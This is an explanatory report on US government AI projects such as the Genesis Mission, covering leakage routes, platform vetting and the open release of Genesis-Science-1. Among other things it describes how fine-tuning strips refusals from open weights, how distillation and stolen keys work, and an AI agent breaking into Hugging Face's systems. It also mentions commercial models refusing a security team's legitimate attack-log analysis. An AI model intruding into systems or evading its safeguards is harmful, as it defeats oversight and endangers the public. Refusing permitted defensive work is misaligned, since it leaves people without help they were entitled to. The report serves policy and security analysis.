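# Government AI projects and the leakage of their capabilities into public use

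## What government AI projects hold and how it can get out

In a government AI project, a state runs, commissions or mainly pays for work to build or adapt artificial intelligence. Such projects range from scientific models at public laboratories to chatbots for soldiers and analysis tools for intelligence officers. Each gives its intended users a capability, meaning something that a system, tool or body of knowledge lets its holder do. Capability leakage is the spread of a capability, by any route, beyond the users and uses its funder intended. For example, a foreign intelligence service may steal the system, an engineer may take a method to a new employer, or the government may publish a model that someone then uses for another purpose.

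The United States has the fullest public record of government AI projects. The Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science across the country's 17 national laboratories, reached 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). More than half of the Pentagon's three million staff have used its portal for AI tools.

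### Weights, fine-tuning and distillation

A modern AI model is a program built around a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model accurately predicts text or whatever other data it works on. The finished weights are files, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

Developers choose how much of this to release. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), orders the options from least to most open. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed model. Next come models that people use through an app, then models that other software can query over an API, a channel for automated requests. Some developers also let customers adjust a model without seeing its weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and a few developers also publish the training data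 and code. Releasing the weights matters most for control. A developer that runs the model on its own machines can monitor requests, refuse some, close accounts and fix a fault for every user at once, but it can do none of this to copies that others have downloaded.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset to change what it knows or does. It costs far less than the original training, which for leading models runs to hundreds of millions of dollars. A laboratory might fine-tune a general model on reactor simulations. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also use fine-tuning to undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests.

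Distillation means training one model on another's answers to give it similar abilities. It requires only those answers, so a customer can do it without access to the weights. Companies often distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they object when rivals distil their models. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security, tells agencies to help companies resist "malicious distillation attacks". Models also memorise some of the text or facts in their training data and can reveal them in their answers, which is a serious problem when the data includes secrets.

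### Three kinds of project

Some models come from public laboratories or from companies working with them. The Department of Energy (2026) has begun a series of open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1. Arcee AI (2026), a private company, will secure the computing power, prepare the data and train the model. Scientists at the national laboratories will supply material, define realistic research tasks and judge the results. Laboratory material is used only after it passes the department's release review. The partners intend to publish the weights with a technical report, but the weights do not appear to be out yet. Not all laboratory work is meant for publication. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, notes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, handles classified AI development within the same programme.

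Defence and intelligence agencies more often start from a commercial model and adapt it. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, to its portal GenAI.mil for staff to use in planning, logistics and paperwork. Nextgov/FCW's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) quotes a defence official as saying that engineers built it "to be separate from the commercial model", because the information it handles may not go into the public product. A former official said that for such a launch, one agency builds the computing environment and the National Security Agency looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the maker of Grok have each received defence contracts worth up to $200 million.

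As far as the public record shows, a single state-run project to build human-level AI is only a proposal. Its advocates usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the state to take over the existing firms. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, President Trump has said he is open to part-ownership. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

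### Levels of secrecy

The US government classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to how badly its disclosure would harm national security. To see classified information, a person needs a clearance for its level and, under the need-to-know rule, must also need the information for their work. For example, an analyst who is cleared for Top Secret but studies Asian shipping may not read classified reports on submarine reactors.

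Below the classified levels, agencies hold a large body of controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires them to protect. It includes export-controlled technical drawings and many personnel records. ChatGPT Mil is allowed to handle CUI. MeriTalk reports that it and a military version of Grok, launched on the same day, are accredited at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that carry its more sensitive unclassified data.

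Agencies separate information by sensitivity using enclaves, which are networks or computing environments approved for one level. Officials call it spillage when protected information reaches a system or person not cleared for it. A guard or filter at an enclave's border can check the markings on ordinary files, but model weights carry no such markings because training blends everything into the same numbers. This makes it harder to carry out one order in NSPM-11, which requires agencies to set up exchanges of data and models that staff can reach from several enclaves.

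### What a project holds, and what can be called back

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the executive order that created one large government AI project, lists what the project holds. The list includes supercomputers, scientific models, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), design tools, automated laboratories and datasets. The order describes the federal scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world. A Department of Energy fact sheet adds that the programme catalogues all its models and agents in one secure, searchable repository. This helps scientists reuse each other's work, but it would also make the models and agents easier for an intruder to find.

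A government AI project's supercomputers are unlikely to be stolen. Everything else it holds is information, and once that leaks, the owner can try to recover every copy or make the copies worthless.

Weights cannot be recovered after a public release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who kept a copy can keep running and sharing it. Stolen weights are just as hard to recover once the thief has moved them elsewhere. Weights lose value over time, however. A general model that led the field two years ago is worth little today, though a specialised one with no public equivalent may stay useful for much longer.

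Training data are just as easy to copy, but how long they stay sensitive varies more. A month-old list of ship positions is nearly worthless, while the dimensions of a weapon component may stay sensitive for decades. Data can also get out inside a model that has memorised them. Deleting the original files does not remove the data from the model, so the owner has to withdraw it and, to be sure, train another without the material. Even this works only if nobody outside has the weights.

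Source code, like data, is hard to contain. Methods are even harder, because a good training technique may be short enough to fit on a page or explain in a conversation, and someone who understands it can use it without keeping a copy. But methods can be too expensive for most people to use, since a technique for training a very large model is of little use to someone without the chips.

Staff also know things that nobody has written down, such as which warning signs to ignore and how to rescue a simulation that has gone wrong halfway. Secrecy agreements can bind people after they leave, and courts can punish those who talk, but the knowledge stays in their heads. For a long time, this knowledge was partly protected because it spread slowly. Genesis-Science-1 would weaken that protection somewhat by design, because Arcee AI plans to train it in "workbenches" that reproduce real research,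 including the logs, partial results and failures, and to collect demonstrations by experts. Know-how that once took years of working beside a colleague to absorb would then be stored in files and model weights.

Finally, a project has outputs, including newly found flaws in software. AI agents can now discover zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google agent, Big Sleep, that reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. Unlike a leaked recipe for a poison, a leaked flaw can be patched if the state warns the maker. The patch protects every machine that installs it, but machines whose owners never update stay exposed, and the state gives up any use it had planned for the flaw.

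### Leakage and its routes

Capability leakage differs from planned release, which is the publication of a model, code or data with the funder's approval. When the Department of Energy publishes Genesis-Science-1, a materials chemist who downloads it will be doing what the department hoped for. If someone else fine-tunes it to help make a chemical weapon, that is leakage, even though the department approved the publication, because the capability has reached a use the department did not intend.

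Stolen personal data, such as medical or personnel files, harms the people it describes and may be useful to a spy, but it does not give the thief an ability that the project created. Spillage, in which data ends up on the wrong network, may leak a great deal of capability if the data is weapons simulation code, but none if it is a payroll list. A rival who works out a method independently has received nothing from the state, though outsiders often find it hard to tell invention from copying.

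The table gives the main routes, with what the funder has agreed to in each case.

| Route | How the capability gets out | What the funder approved |
|---|---|---|
| Release | People download published weights, data or code and put them to unintended uses | The publication |
| Shared access | Outside users of a public platform misuse its models and data or pass them on | The users' accounts |
| Secrets absorbed in training | A model reveals protected material to someone not cleared for it | The training |
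| Theft | An intruder or insider copies weights, data or tools | Nothing |
| Copying through queries | A user collects a model's answers and trains another model on them | Ordinary use, at most |
| Exposure through use | A tool leaves traces or copies with its target, who studies and reuses it | The operation |

Theft is the only route that requires a break-in or a disloyal employee. On the others, the funder has usually given outsiders some access, for a reason it thought good. Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, for example, runs a service that lets researchers query open-weight and specialised scientific models, including commercial and in-house ones, on its machines, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). Closing the service to outsiders would remove one possible route for leaks but defeat much of its purpose.

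A single leak can also involve more than one route. A thief may enter a shared platform with a researcher's stolen password, and distillation may transfer a secret from one model to another. A control that works well on one route can be irrelevant to another. For example, encrypting stored weights makes them harder to steal but doesn't stop a user from extracting information by repeatedly questioning the model.

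### What the state adds to commercial models

In 2026, the evidence mostly suggests that the most powerful AI a government has is no better than what the public can buy. The strongest general models are commercial, and US policy assumes this. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allows them to develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. It also orders faster purchasing, with the aim of "closing the capability gap" between the public and national security staff. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), the order reflects a growing view in the White House that the agencies are too slow.

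ChatGPT Mil shows how government tools can fall behind public ones. Work on a version for controlled information began in February 2026. OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, but it arrived at the end of August, and the public could use ChatGPT throughout. The funding also suggests that government tools lag, since a contract capped at $200 million would hardly pay for building one leading model from scratch.

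A secret model would not appear in this evidence, and NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. Still, a president whose agencies already had something better than the commercial models would have little reason to order those agencies to catch up with the public.

If that reading is right, most of what a state can leak is what it adds to commercial technology: its data, the specialised training it gives a model, the tools it builds and the discoveries it makes with them. Models that can write code or summarise reports are already on sale, and Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. However, an agency that runs a closed commercial model on government machines may hold the weights of a model that the public can query but not download. A leak of those weights would expose the company's work, regardless of what the state had added.

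This would change if governments got the best models before anyone else, which may be happening on a small scale. Modern Diplomacy's *What Happens When the US Military Puts AI in Charge* (2026) describes voluntary arrangements that give agencies access to frontier models up to 30 days before public release, so an agency could have access to a general capability that the public lacks for a few weeks. The article attributes these arrangements to NSPM-11, but the published text of NSPM-11 contains no such clause. They more likely come from an executive order signed three days before NSPM-11, which set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyber operations (Fudan University, 2026).

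A government could also gain a lead in a narrow field. A laboratory with decades of unpublished weapons or materials data might train a model that no company could match in that field, even if the model were worse than a free chatbot at other tasks, such as writing. NSPM-11 calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities able to run "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Such facilities would make larger projects of this kind possible. If a state took over the leading companies, or built a single project that overtook them, its general-purpose model would become the most valuable thing it could lose.

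## Who is let into a shared national AI platform

The Genesis Mission relies heavily on people outside the government. The Department of Energy wants researchers at universities and companies to use its data, models and supercomputers, and is building the American Science and Security Platform to connect these resources. Outside teams get access through the American Science Cloud, an online service that links the national laboratories.

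Because approved users can misuse what they reach or pass it on, much depends on whom the department lets in.

### What the executive order requires

Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for the platform's security. Under section 3(b), the Secretary must follow the rules on classified information, supply-chain security and federal cybersecurity. Section 5(c), as published in the Federal Register, requires the Secretary to set "uniform and stringent" rules for how outsiders reach datasets, models and computers, and to make those outsiders comply with privacy, classification and export-control law. (Export controls restrict the transfer of certain goods, software and technical information to foreign countries and people.) The Secretary must also set procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting" for anyone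 who wants access.

The order sets deadlines for much of the technical work. For example, the Secretary had 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem. The order sets no deadline for the vetting procedures or the access rules, and it does not define the highest standards. Other provisions favour openness. Partnerships must "maximize public benefit", trainees on new fellowships and internships are to have access to the platform, and the president's science adviser must look for opportunities to work with other countries.

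Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, pointed out that the order left open the main questions about access: who could use the platform, how the department would vet them, and whether the platform would serve science broadly or only national security. They expected the platform to start small, with federal researchers and a few partners. They also noted that vetting would not prevent a company's scientists from combining a federal model or dataset with experiments in their own laboratory, where the rules attached to federal funding may not apply.

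The Genesis Mission grew quickly. In July 2026 the Energy Department announced 278 awards to teams from 342 institutions, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, and by October the programme had 297 projects. At five members each, the 278 teams would include about 1,400 people. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that twenty federal agencies also joined in July, with more than $5 billion between them. The mission's new challenges include using AI agents to speed up the design of weapons components.

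American Science Cloud's *Frequently Asked Questions* so far limits access to the platform to Phase I teams, which run small nine-month projects. These teams must also have the department's approval to use its Model Access Gateway, which connects users to AI models.

### From award to account

A chemist at an American university who has never worked with the Department of Energy and wants to use the platform to study battery materials first needs an award. The department set the terms in its March 2026 call for applications, *The Genesis Mission: Transforming Science and Energy with AI*. A Phase I award is worth $500,000 to $750,000, and the team must include at least two of three kinds of partner: national laboratories, companies, and universities or non-profits.

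Besides judging the science, the department reviews each application for undue influence by foreign governments. Officials examine the CVs and disclosures of "covered individuals", meaning the project's leaders and anyone else the department designates. If they find a serious risk, they can refuse the award or make the team drop someone, and the applicant cannot appeal. Covered individuals must certify that they do not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, such as one in which a foreign state pays researchers to hand over unpublished work. The applicant must also certify that no participant in the project is an "entity of concern", a category that includes companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and anyone the Secretary considers an unmanageable threat.

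These checks focus on senior people. A graduate student who runs the models every day may not be a covered individual, in which case the department sees the student's disclosures only if it asks for them. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the review is because the disclosures are confidential. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026) says the department wants to give applicants' business concerns "maximal protection".

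*Getting Started*, from American Science Cloud, says that after receiving the award, the chemist must still complete a questionnaire about the resources the project needs and wait for approval to use the gateway. Then every member of the team applies for an account. Staff review each application but do not publish their criteria. According to the call for applications, people who need the department's computers "may require individual vetting", so the department can decide how many of them to investigate.

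Once the chemist has an account and a project, teammates ask to join the project, and the chemist or a co-leader accepts or rejects them. One advantage is that a project leader knows who is doing the research, which a distant official does not. But a leader could also admit an account holder who has no part in the work, through carelessness or dishonesty.

Users then sign in through federated identity, meaning the platform accepts a login from their home institution instead of issuing its own. One login opens all the American Science Cloud's services, as its *Federated ID / SSO* explains. Gina Tourassi of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told FedScoop that this single sign-on was an administrative challenge as well as a technical one. The department intends to extend it to any partner, including private companies.

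For now, the accepted institutions are the department and some of its laboratories. The chemist's university is not among them, so the chemist has to create a separate account with a password of at least 16 characters.

Federated login gives users fewer passwords to manage and lets an institution end a departing employee's access everywhere at once. But it also makes the platform's security depend on each institution's. Someone who steals a physicist's laboratory login may be able to open everything the physicist uses on the American Science Cloud, and a university that is slow to close old accounts would leave former staff with access. The public guide does not list the security standards an institution must meet before the platform accepts its logins.

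### Keys, data and computing

With an account, the chemist can create a key, a string of characters that software sends with each request to show that it comes from an approved user. The department demonstrated this in a video at its summit on 22 July 2026. "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working," the narrator said. The timetable in American Science Cloud's *MyAmSC* gave 1 August, ten days after the summit, as the date when users could start creating keys in the portal.

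The Department of Energy's *OPENCODE CLI* (2026), a setup card for researchers, explains how to use a key with OpenCode, a coding agent that can read and edit files and run commands. The chemist installs OpenCode on an ordinary computer and stores the key there. The agent can then use commercial models, including GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.8, through the gateway.

Anyone who copies the key can send requests in the chemist's name until it stops working, so the department advises users to keep keys out of shared project files. A thief would mainly be using up the team's allowance and would gain little new capability, since the public can buy access to these models.

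The chemist's files are a more serious concern. A coding agent sends some of what it reads to the model, so unpublished data can travel from a laptop through the gateway to wherever the model runs. Neither the setup card nor American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* states whether staff monitor the traffic for misuse.

A stolen key would matter more if the gateway offered models with no public equivalent. The executive order includes plans for specialised scientific models trained on federal data. Someone with a stolen key could use such a model to do things that no commercial model allows, or collect its answers for distillation.

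The platform's datasets vary widely in sensitivity. Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago, provides petabytes of storage for the American Science Cloud, according to AZoM's *American Science Cloud Accelerates Discovery Across Disciplines Using Advanced AI Techniques*. Its data includes measurements from the Large Hadron Collider in Switzerland and France. Physicists from many countries already work on these measurements together, so sharing them more widely would give a hostile state very little. But the order also covers proprietary data, and a company that contributes test results will care a great deal about who downloads them.

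American Science Cloud's *MAG* describes a catalogue that lists each dataset's location and access method. The public guides do not explain who decides whether an outside team may use a sensitive dataset, or whether the team may keep a copy when its project ends. The second point matters because closing an account does not delete files the user has already downloaded.

For large calculations, the chemist needs time on a laboratory's computers. The American Science Cloud gives resources to projects, so only project members can use them. Each computing centre also has its own rules. In late 2024, NERSC, a supercomputing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, required users to get approval for export-controlled software or technical data. Within the system, the centre relied mainly on file permissions, which let a file's owner choose who else can read it. Users were fully responsible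 for protecting their own files. This suits open science, where people want to share, but one wrong setting can expose a team's work to other users of the machine.

### Taking results out

Applicants may propose only research whose results can appear in scholarly journals. They may not include certain unclassified information about nuclear facilities or Restricted Data, the legal category that covers nuclear weapon design. The department relies on these initial conditions, and the call for applications describes no inspection of results as they leave the platform.

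The department then expects the team to publish. The papers must be free to read, and the team must supply a plan for managing and sharing its data. The government normally gets unlimited rights in data the project produces, including the right to give copies to the public, although it can agree to protect commercially valuable data for up to five years. It may also add a successful model to the American Science Cloud, where other teams could use it.

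Teams that keep to these terms should have few government secrets to leak. But the department decides what is publishable before anyone knows what the project will find. A model that the chemist builds to find stable battery electrolytes might also be good at predicting which compounds are explosive. Export-control law would still apply, and the call reminds applicants that they must obey it, but the team would have to notice the problem itself.

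### Open, restricted and classified environments

The chemist will work in the open part of the platform. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* must build a system that also operates in restricted and classified environments. The laboratories distinguish open from restricted science by protection levels. Lee's *The Genesis Mission has a security problem* gives PL2 as the level for open science and PL3 for restricted science, each with its own controls on access and data. Restricted science would typically mean unclassified work that the law still limits, such as research with export-controlled designs.

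Restricted Data, despite its name, is classified and needs a separate system rather than a restricted environment. The National Nuclear Security Administration has authorised its first cloud environment for such data, built with Amazon Web Services, and will use it for the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

The harm an outside user could do depends largely on how well these environments are kept apart. If the separation holds, someone who misuses the chemist's account can reach open data and commercial models but no weapons codes. But the department plans to use a common software design for AI agents on open and classified systems. This need not connect the two, but a flaw in shared code would exist in both. An attacker could find the flaw by studying the open version, then try to exploit it on the classified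 one, perhaps with an insider's help.

### Foreign nationals

The chemist's doctoral student may well be a citizen of another country, which the call for applications allows. Project members, including the leader, don't have to be American citizens or permanent residents, but they must have the legal right to do the work where it takes place. Foreign institutions may join a team but not lead one, and the Department of Energy advises applicants to show that a foreign partner has skills that no American partner could offer.

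National laboratories also restrict access under DOE Order 142.3B, which governs foreign nationals' access to the Department of Energy's unclassified sites, information and technology. Under the March 2026 call, this is separate from the security review of applicants, so a foreign student whose team has won an award may still need a laboratory's approval. Congress set stricter rules for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. The defence authorisation act for 2025 barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from these laboratories' non-public areas from April 2025, unless the department granted a waiver.

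A ban on entering a building has little effect on remote users. The student might use the gateway from a university office and never visit a laboratory. The call does not specify whether a gateway key counts as access under Order 142.3B. If it does, the laboratories could have many more reviews to do. If not, the student could use the platform with no check beyond the account application and the chemist's approval.

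Excluding foreign nationals altogether would make some kinds of spying harder, but it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from recruiting an American or stealing an American's password. It would also shut out many of the graduate students who do much of the work in American university laboratories.

Other public computing programmes leave more of the checking to project leaders. ACCESS, a National Science Foundation programme, allocates time on research computers around the United States. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* requires project leaders to make sure that none of their users is subject to a federal research-security prohibition, and to remove people who are no longer authorised. Jetstream2, a research cloud available through ACCESS, generally allows publishable research from any country that is not under US export sanctions.

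The Department of Energy is stricter about who can start a project, since its own officials look into project leaders' foreign ties. Once a project is running, though, the department also relies on the project leader to decide who joins.

### Whether security has kept pace

In June 2026 Lee argued that the department was connecting its supercomputers to the outside world faster than it was learning to secure them. These machines were once isolated and used by a small group of vetted researchers, and their operators avoided security measures that would slow calculations. The Genesis Mission links the machines to commercial clouds, AI agents and many more people.

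Lee's first concern is verifying users' identities. A single job may now run partly on a laboratory machine and partly in a commercial cloud, using data from a shared store, so several organisations have to trust the same login. Lee argues that businesses have solved this problem but federal supercomputing centres mostly have not.

Lee also worries about the software supply chain, the outside code on which a system depends. AI research uses a lot of open-source software, and an attacker who tampered with one widely used package could get malicious code running on a government supercomputer. The larger user population also makes malicious insiders harder to spot. Analysts need to know what normal use looks like to recognise suspicious behaviour, and he doubts that the laboratories have the records or the staff for this.

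Lee has a commercial interest in the subject. He is a director at ShorePoint, which sells cybersecurity services to federal agencies, and his proposed remedies include security assessments and better monitoring. The one real attack he cites, the SolarWinds software compromise, comes from business computing. He gives no example of a break-in at a federal supercomputing centre or in the Genesis Mission.

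Even so, some public evidence supports him, particularly on software. One of the installation methods on the department's OpenCode card is a command that downloads and runs a script from the developer's website. If an attacker had altered the script, the altered version would run on the researcher's computer, where the gateway key is stored. Programmers often install software this way, and the computer at risk would be the researcher's own, not a supercomputer. But the department's users still depend on the security of a website that the department does not control.

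The department clearly knows about dangers of this kind. Its call for applications offers money for tools to detect tampering with scientific datasets and spot attacks on AI models as they happen. This suggests that it takes the problem seriously and that, in March 2026, it did not consider the existing tools good enough.

The department does not appear to have answered Lee directly. Its infrastructure team describes the platform as secure and promises to protect data and models at each level of classification. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* attributes the platform's scientific value to joining computers, data and experimental facilities into one system. Williams made the best case for moving quickly at an Amazon Web Services event. He said that AI companies now outspend the government and set the pace, so an isolated system built by an agency will be out of date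 by the time it is finished.

Lee would largely agree with this, since he calls shared computing a strategic necessity. He and the department disagree mainly about whether security is keeping up. The department has so far admitted only approved Phase I teams, which gives it some time to fix problems while it has fairly few users. It will have less room for mistakes once companies and hundreds of universities can sign in with their own logins.

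Figures on refused accounts, cancelled keys and detected intrusions would help outsiders judge how well the controls work. Around the mission's first anniversary, public attention was mostly on money. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, had been pressing Congress for funding for months. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil hoped for an "Internet of Science" and denied diverting funds from other research.

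The executive order also requires the Secretary to report annually to the President, with the first report due by 24 November 2026. It is unclear whether the Secretary met that deadline. The report must cover the platform's operation, users, partnerships and scientific results. The order does not require the Secretary to include vetting or security incidents, or to publish the report.

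## Releasing publicly funded models for anyone to download

Some government AI projects deliberately make their results public. The main American example is Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), the open-weight science model that the Department of Energy and Arcee AI announced in July 2026. Users of the Genesis platform need an account and a place on an approved project, but anyone will be able to download GS1. Once the weights are public, neither the department nor Arcee can control who uses them, so any check on misuse has to come before publication.

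### How the department and Arcee are making the model

GS1 will have roughly a trillion weights. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as built on the next generation of Trinity, the company's family of open-weight models. Arcee spends little for an AI developer. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that all of the company's 2025 models, including one with 400 billion weights, cost about $20 million in total, including salaries.

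The partners want GS1 to handle the messy parts of scientific computing, such as repairing an old Fortran program, restarting a simulation that stopped halfway or working out which of two conflicting logs to trust. Its first subjects include materials science, energy systems and updating code for supercomputers.

Suppose a group at a national laboratory has ten years of logs from simulations of battery materials and wants GS1 trained on them. The group applies through a website that Argonne runs, describing the logs and proposing terms of use but not yet handing over any files. The Department of Energy then reviews the application in five stages, called gates. The first four cover the material's scientific relevance, the rights in it and how it must be handled, whether experts and tests are ready, and how it would fit into the technical system. The fifth is the final decision. Universities,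 laboratories and companies advise on the process. The department does not appear to have published the criteria for passing each gate, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the "rights and handling" gate is, which is probably where a reviewer would ask whether the material is safe to share.

The logs must also pass the department's release review. Laboratories normally use such reviews to keep classified, export-controlled and commercially confidential information out of publications. The reviews suit papers and datasets, which a reviewer can examine one at a time. A model is harder to review because it learns from all its training data together. A reviewer might rightly find each of a thousand failed simulations harmless, yet a model trained on all of them could learn a skill at running such simulations that no single log reveals.

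The first reviewers had only two or three weeks for the gates and the release review, unless a laboratory had cleared its material beforehand. Applications to supply data for the early stage of training were due on 14 August 2026, and the data was due on 28 August. For data used later in training, the deadlines were 25 August and 14 September.

Arcee pretrains the model on large amounts of scientific text, code and documentation, then post-trains it on research tasks in the workbenches and on experts' demonstrations. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* describes a "governed execution system" that will give the model only approved tools, run them in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and record its prompts, commands and changes to code. People must approve decisions that affect safety, security, publication or the use of computing resources. Scientists judge whether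 the results are sound and reproducible. Arcee will then publish the weights with a technical report, workbench materials and demonstrations.

### Testing for misuse

None of these published steps tests what the finished model could do for someone with harmful aims. The gates and the release review cover the material that goes into the model. The scientists' evaluations measure whether GS1 is good at science, and a model could pass them all and still be good at planning the synthesis of a nerve agent. The approvals and logs protect an institution that uses the execution system, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without that system.

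The Department of Energy promises to test Genesis models in general for robustness, validity and safety, but it does not appear to have explained what the safety tests would involve for GS1. Arcee AI is responsible for both evaluation and release (Arcee AI, 2026). The company may be planning unannounced misuse tests, which the technical report could describe. Still, it would be evaluating its own model, and it has a commercial interest in publishing an impressive model on time. Neither partner seems to have said who could stop the release if a test went badly.

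OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company's researchers imitated an attacker. They trained the larger model to comply with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. The retrained model was weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, and at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available.

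The Department of Energy and Arcee still have time to do something similar. Arcee planned to release GS1 before the end of 2026, but does not appear to have done so by early December. FedScoop and a Department of Energy newsletter described the model as under development. Arcee AI's *Building Open Intelligence* lists GS1 only as an announcement, alongside Trinity models that people can already use.

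### Why release is final

A developer can delay the release of a model's weights but can't reverse it, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares the timing of several releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, opened Kimi K3 to online users in July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later.

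Fixes made after release reach only the users who download them. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss public model from 2025, planned a filter to remove personal data from its answers when people ask for deletion. They advise users to check for a new version every six months, but anyone who doesn't will still have the original model indefinitely.

The publisher also can no longer see what people do with the model. A hosting site may count downloads or ask for a name, but one person can pass the files to thousands of others. If someone used GS1 to help design an explosive, the department would probably learn of it only from a police investigation.

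A determined user can remove safeguards built into a model's weights, as Wallace and colleagues showed by training gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Refusals come from a late stage of training that changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the user has to supply the missing material. Refusals still deter people who lack the skill or patience to remove them.

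GS1's size will also limit who can run it at first. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. GS1 should need fewer, but the full model won't run on an ordinary laptop. A state or a large company could easily afford the hardware, and others can rent it or wait for someone to distil a smaller version. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published six smaller models alongside its R1 model in January 2025.

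### Arguments for release

Scientists want to be able to repeat each other's work. If a chemist uses a commercial model in 2026 and the company replaces it in 2027, nobody can run the same analysis again. According to MeriTalk's *DOE’s Argonne Lab Debuts AI Inference Service for Researchers*, vendors' models may change without notice, and Argonne designed its service to be more stable.

A laboratory that holds a model's weights is also free from a vendor's prices and rules, which can matter in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models. Its security team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but they refused requests that contained real attack code. As Commey recounts, the team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on machines it controlled,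 which also kept the evidence from reaching any outside AI company.

These are good reasons for a laboratory to hold a model's weights, but it can do so without making them public. The department could license a model, run it on its own machines and keep one version for as long as it liked. Commey suggests a similar arrangement for emergency responders, who could keep a vetted model in reserve without publishing it. A small university would find such a licence harder to negotiate and would gain more from publication. However, many small universities would have to use a model as large as GS1 through a shared service anyway.

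Reflection AI, an American company that will supply open-weight models to the national laboratories, has promoted openness more boldly. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) quotes the company's claim that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model". The company has an obvious interest in this view. The department evidently doesn't share it, since its gateway gives Genesis researchers access to closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

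Taxpayers also have a claim on what they paid for. The laboratories' data and decades of experience are public assets, and it would be unfair for only one company to profit from a model built on them. But the public rarely gets everything it funds. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that Genesis teams typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. A free online service could give the public most of the benefit of GS1 while letting the department refuse dangerous requests. It is also unclear how much public money is going into the model, since Arcee secured the computing power.

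Competition with China is probably the most influential argument in Washington for releasing open models. Chinese laboratories led in open-weight models for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years (The Record, 2026). They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and building up American open models. A company that needs to adapt a model and run it privately may have little use for a closed American product, so a ban would hurt it unless it had a good open alternative.

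But American companies are already supplying alternatives. Nvidia and Reflection both released open models for businesses in 2026. Reflection says its model, Beam, scores about as well as GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils open AI model to rival Chinese models*. This weakens the case for a general-purpose model from the state, so the case for GS1 has to rest more on its scientific training, since few companies would pay to build a model good at rescuing old Fortran simulations. However, Chinese laboratories could download GS1 too, and they would gain most from that specialised training.

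### Arguments against release

The main objection to release is that it is permanent. A model published too soon may enable harm for as long as anyone keeps the files, whereas waiting too long deprives researchers of some months of use.

Supporters of release can answer that old models lose their importance. This is a good answer for skills such as writing code, which every new model has, but not for rare expertise from a national laboratory, which later public models may never learn.

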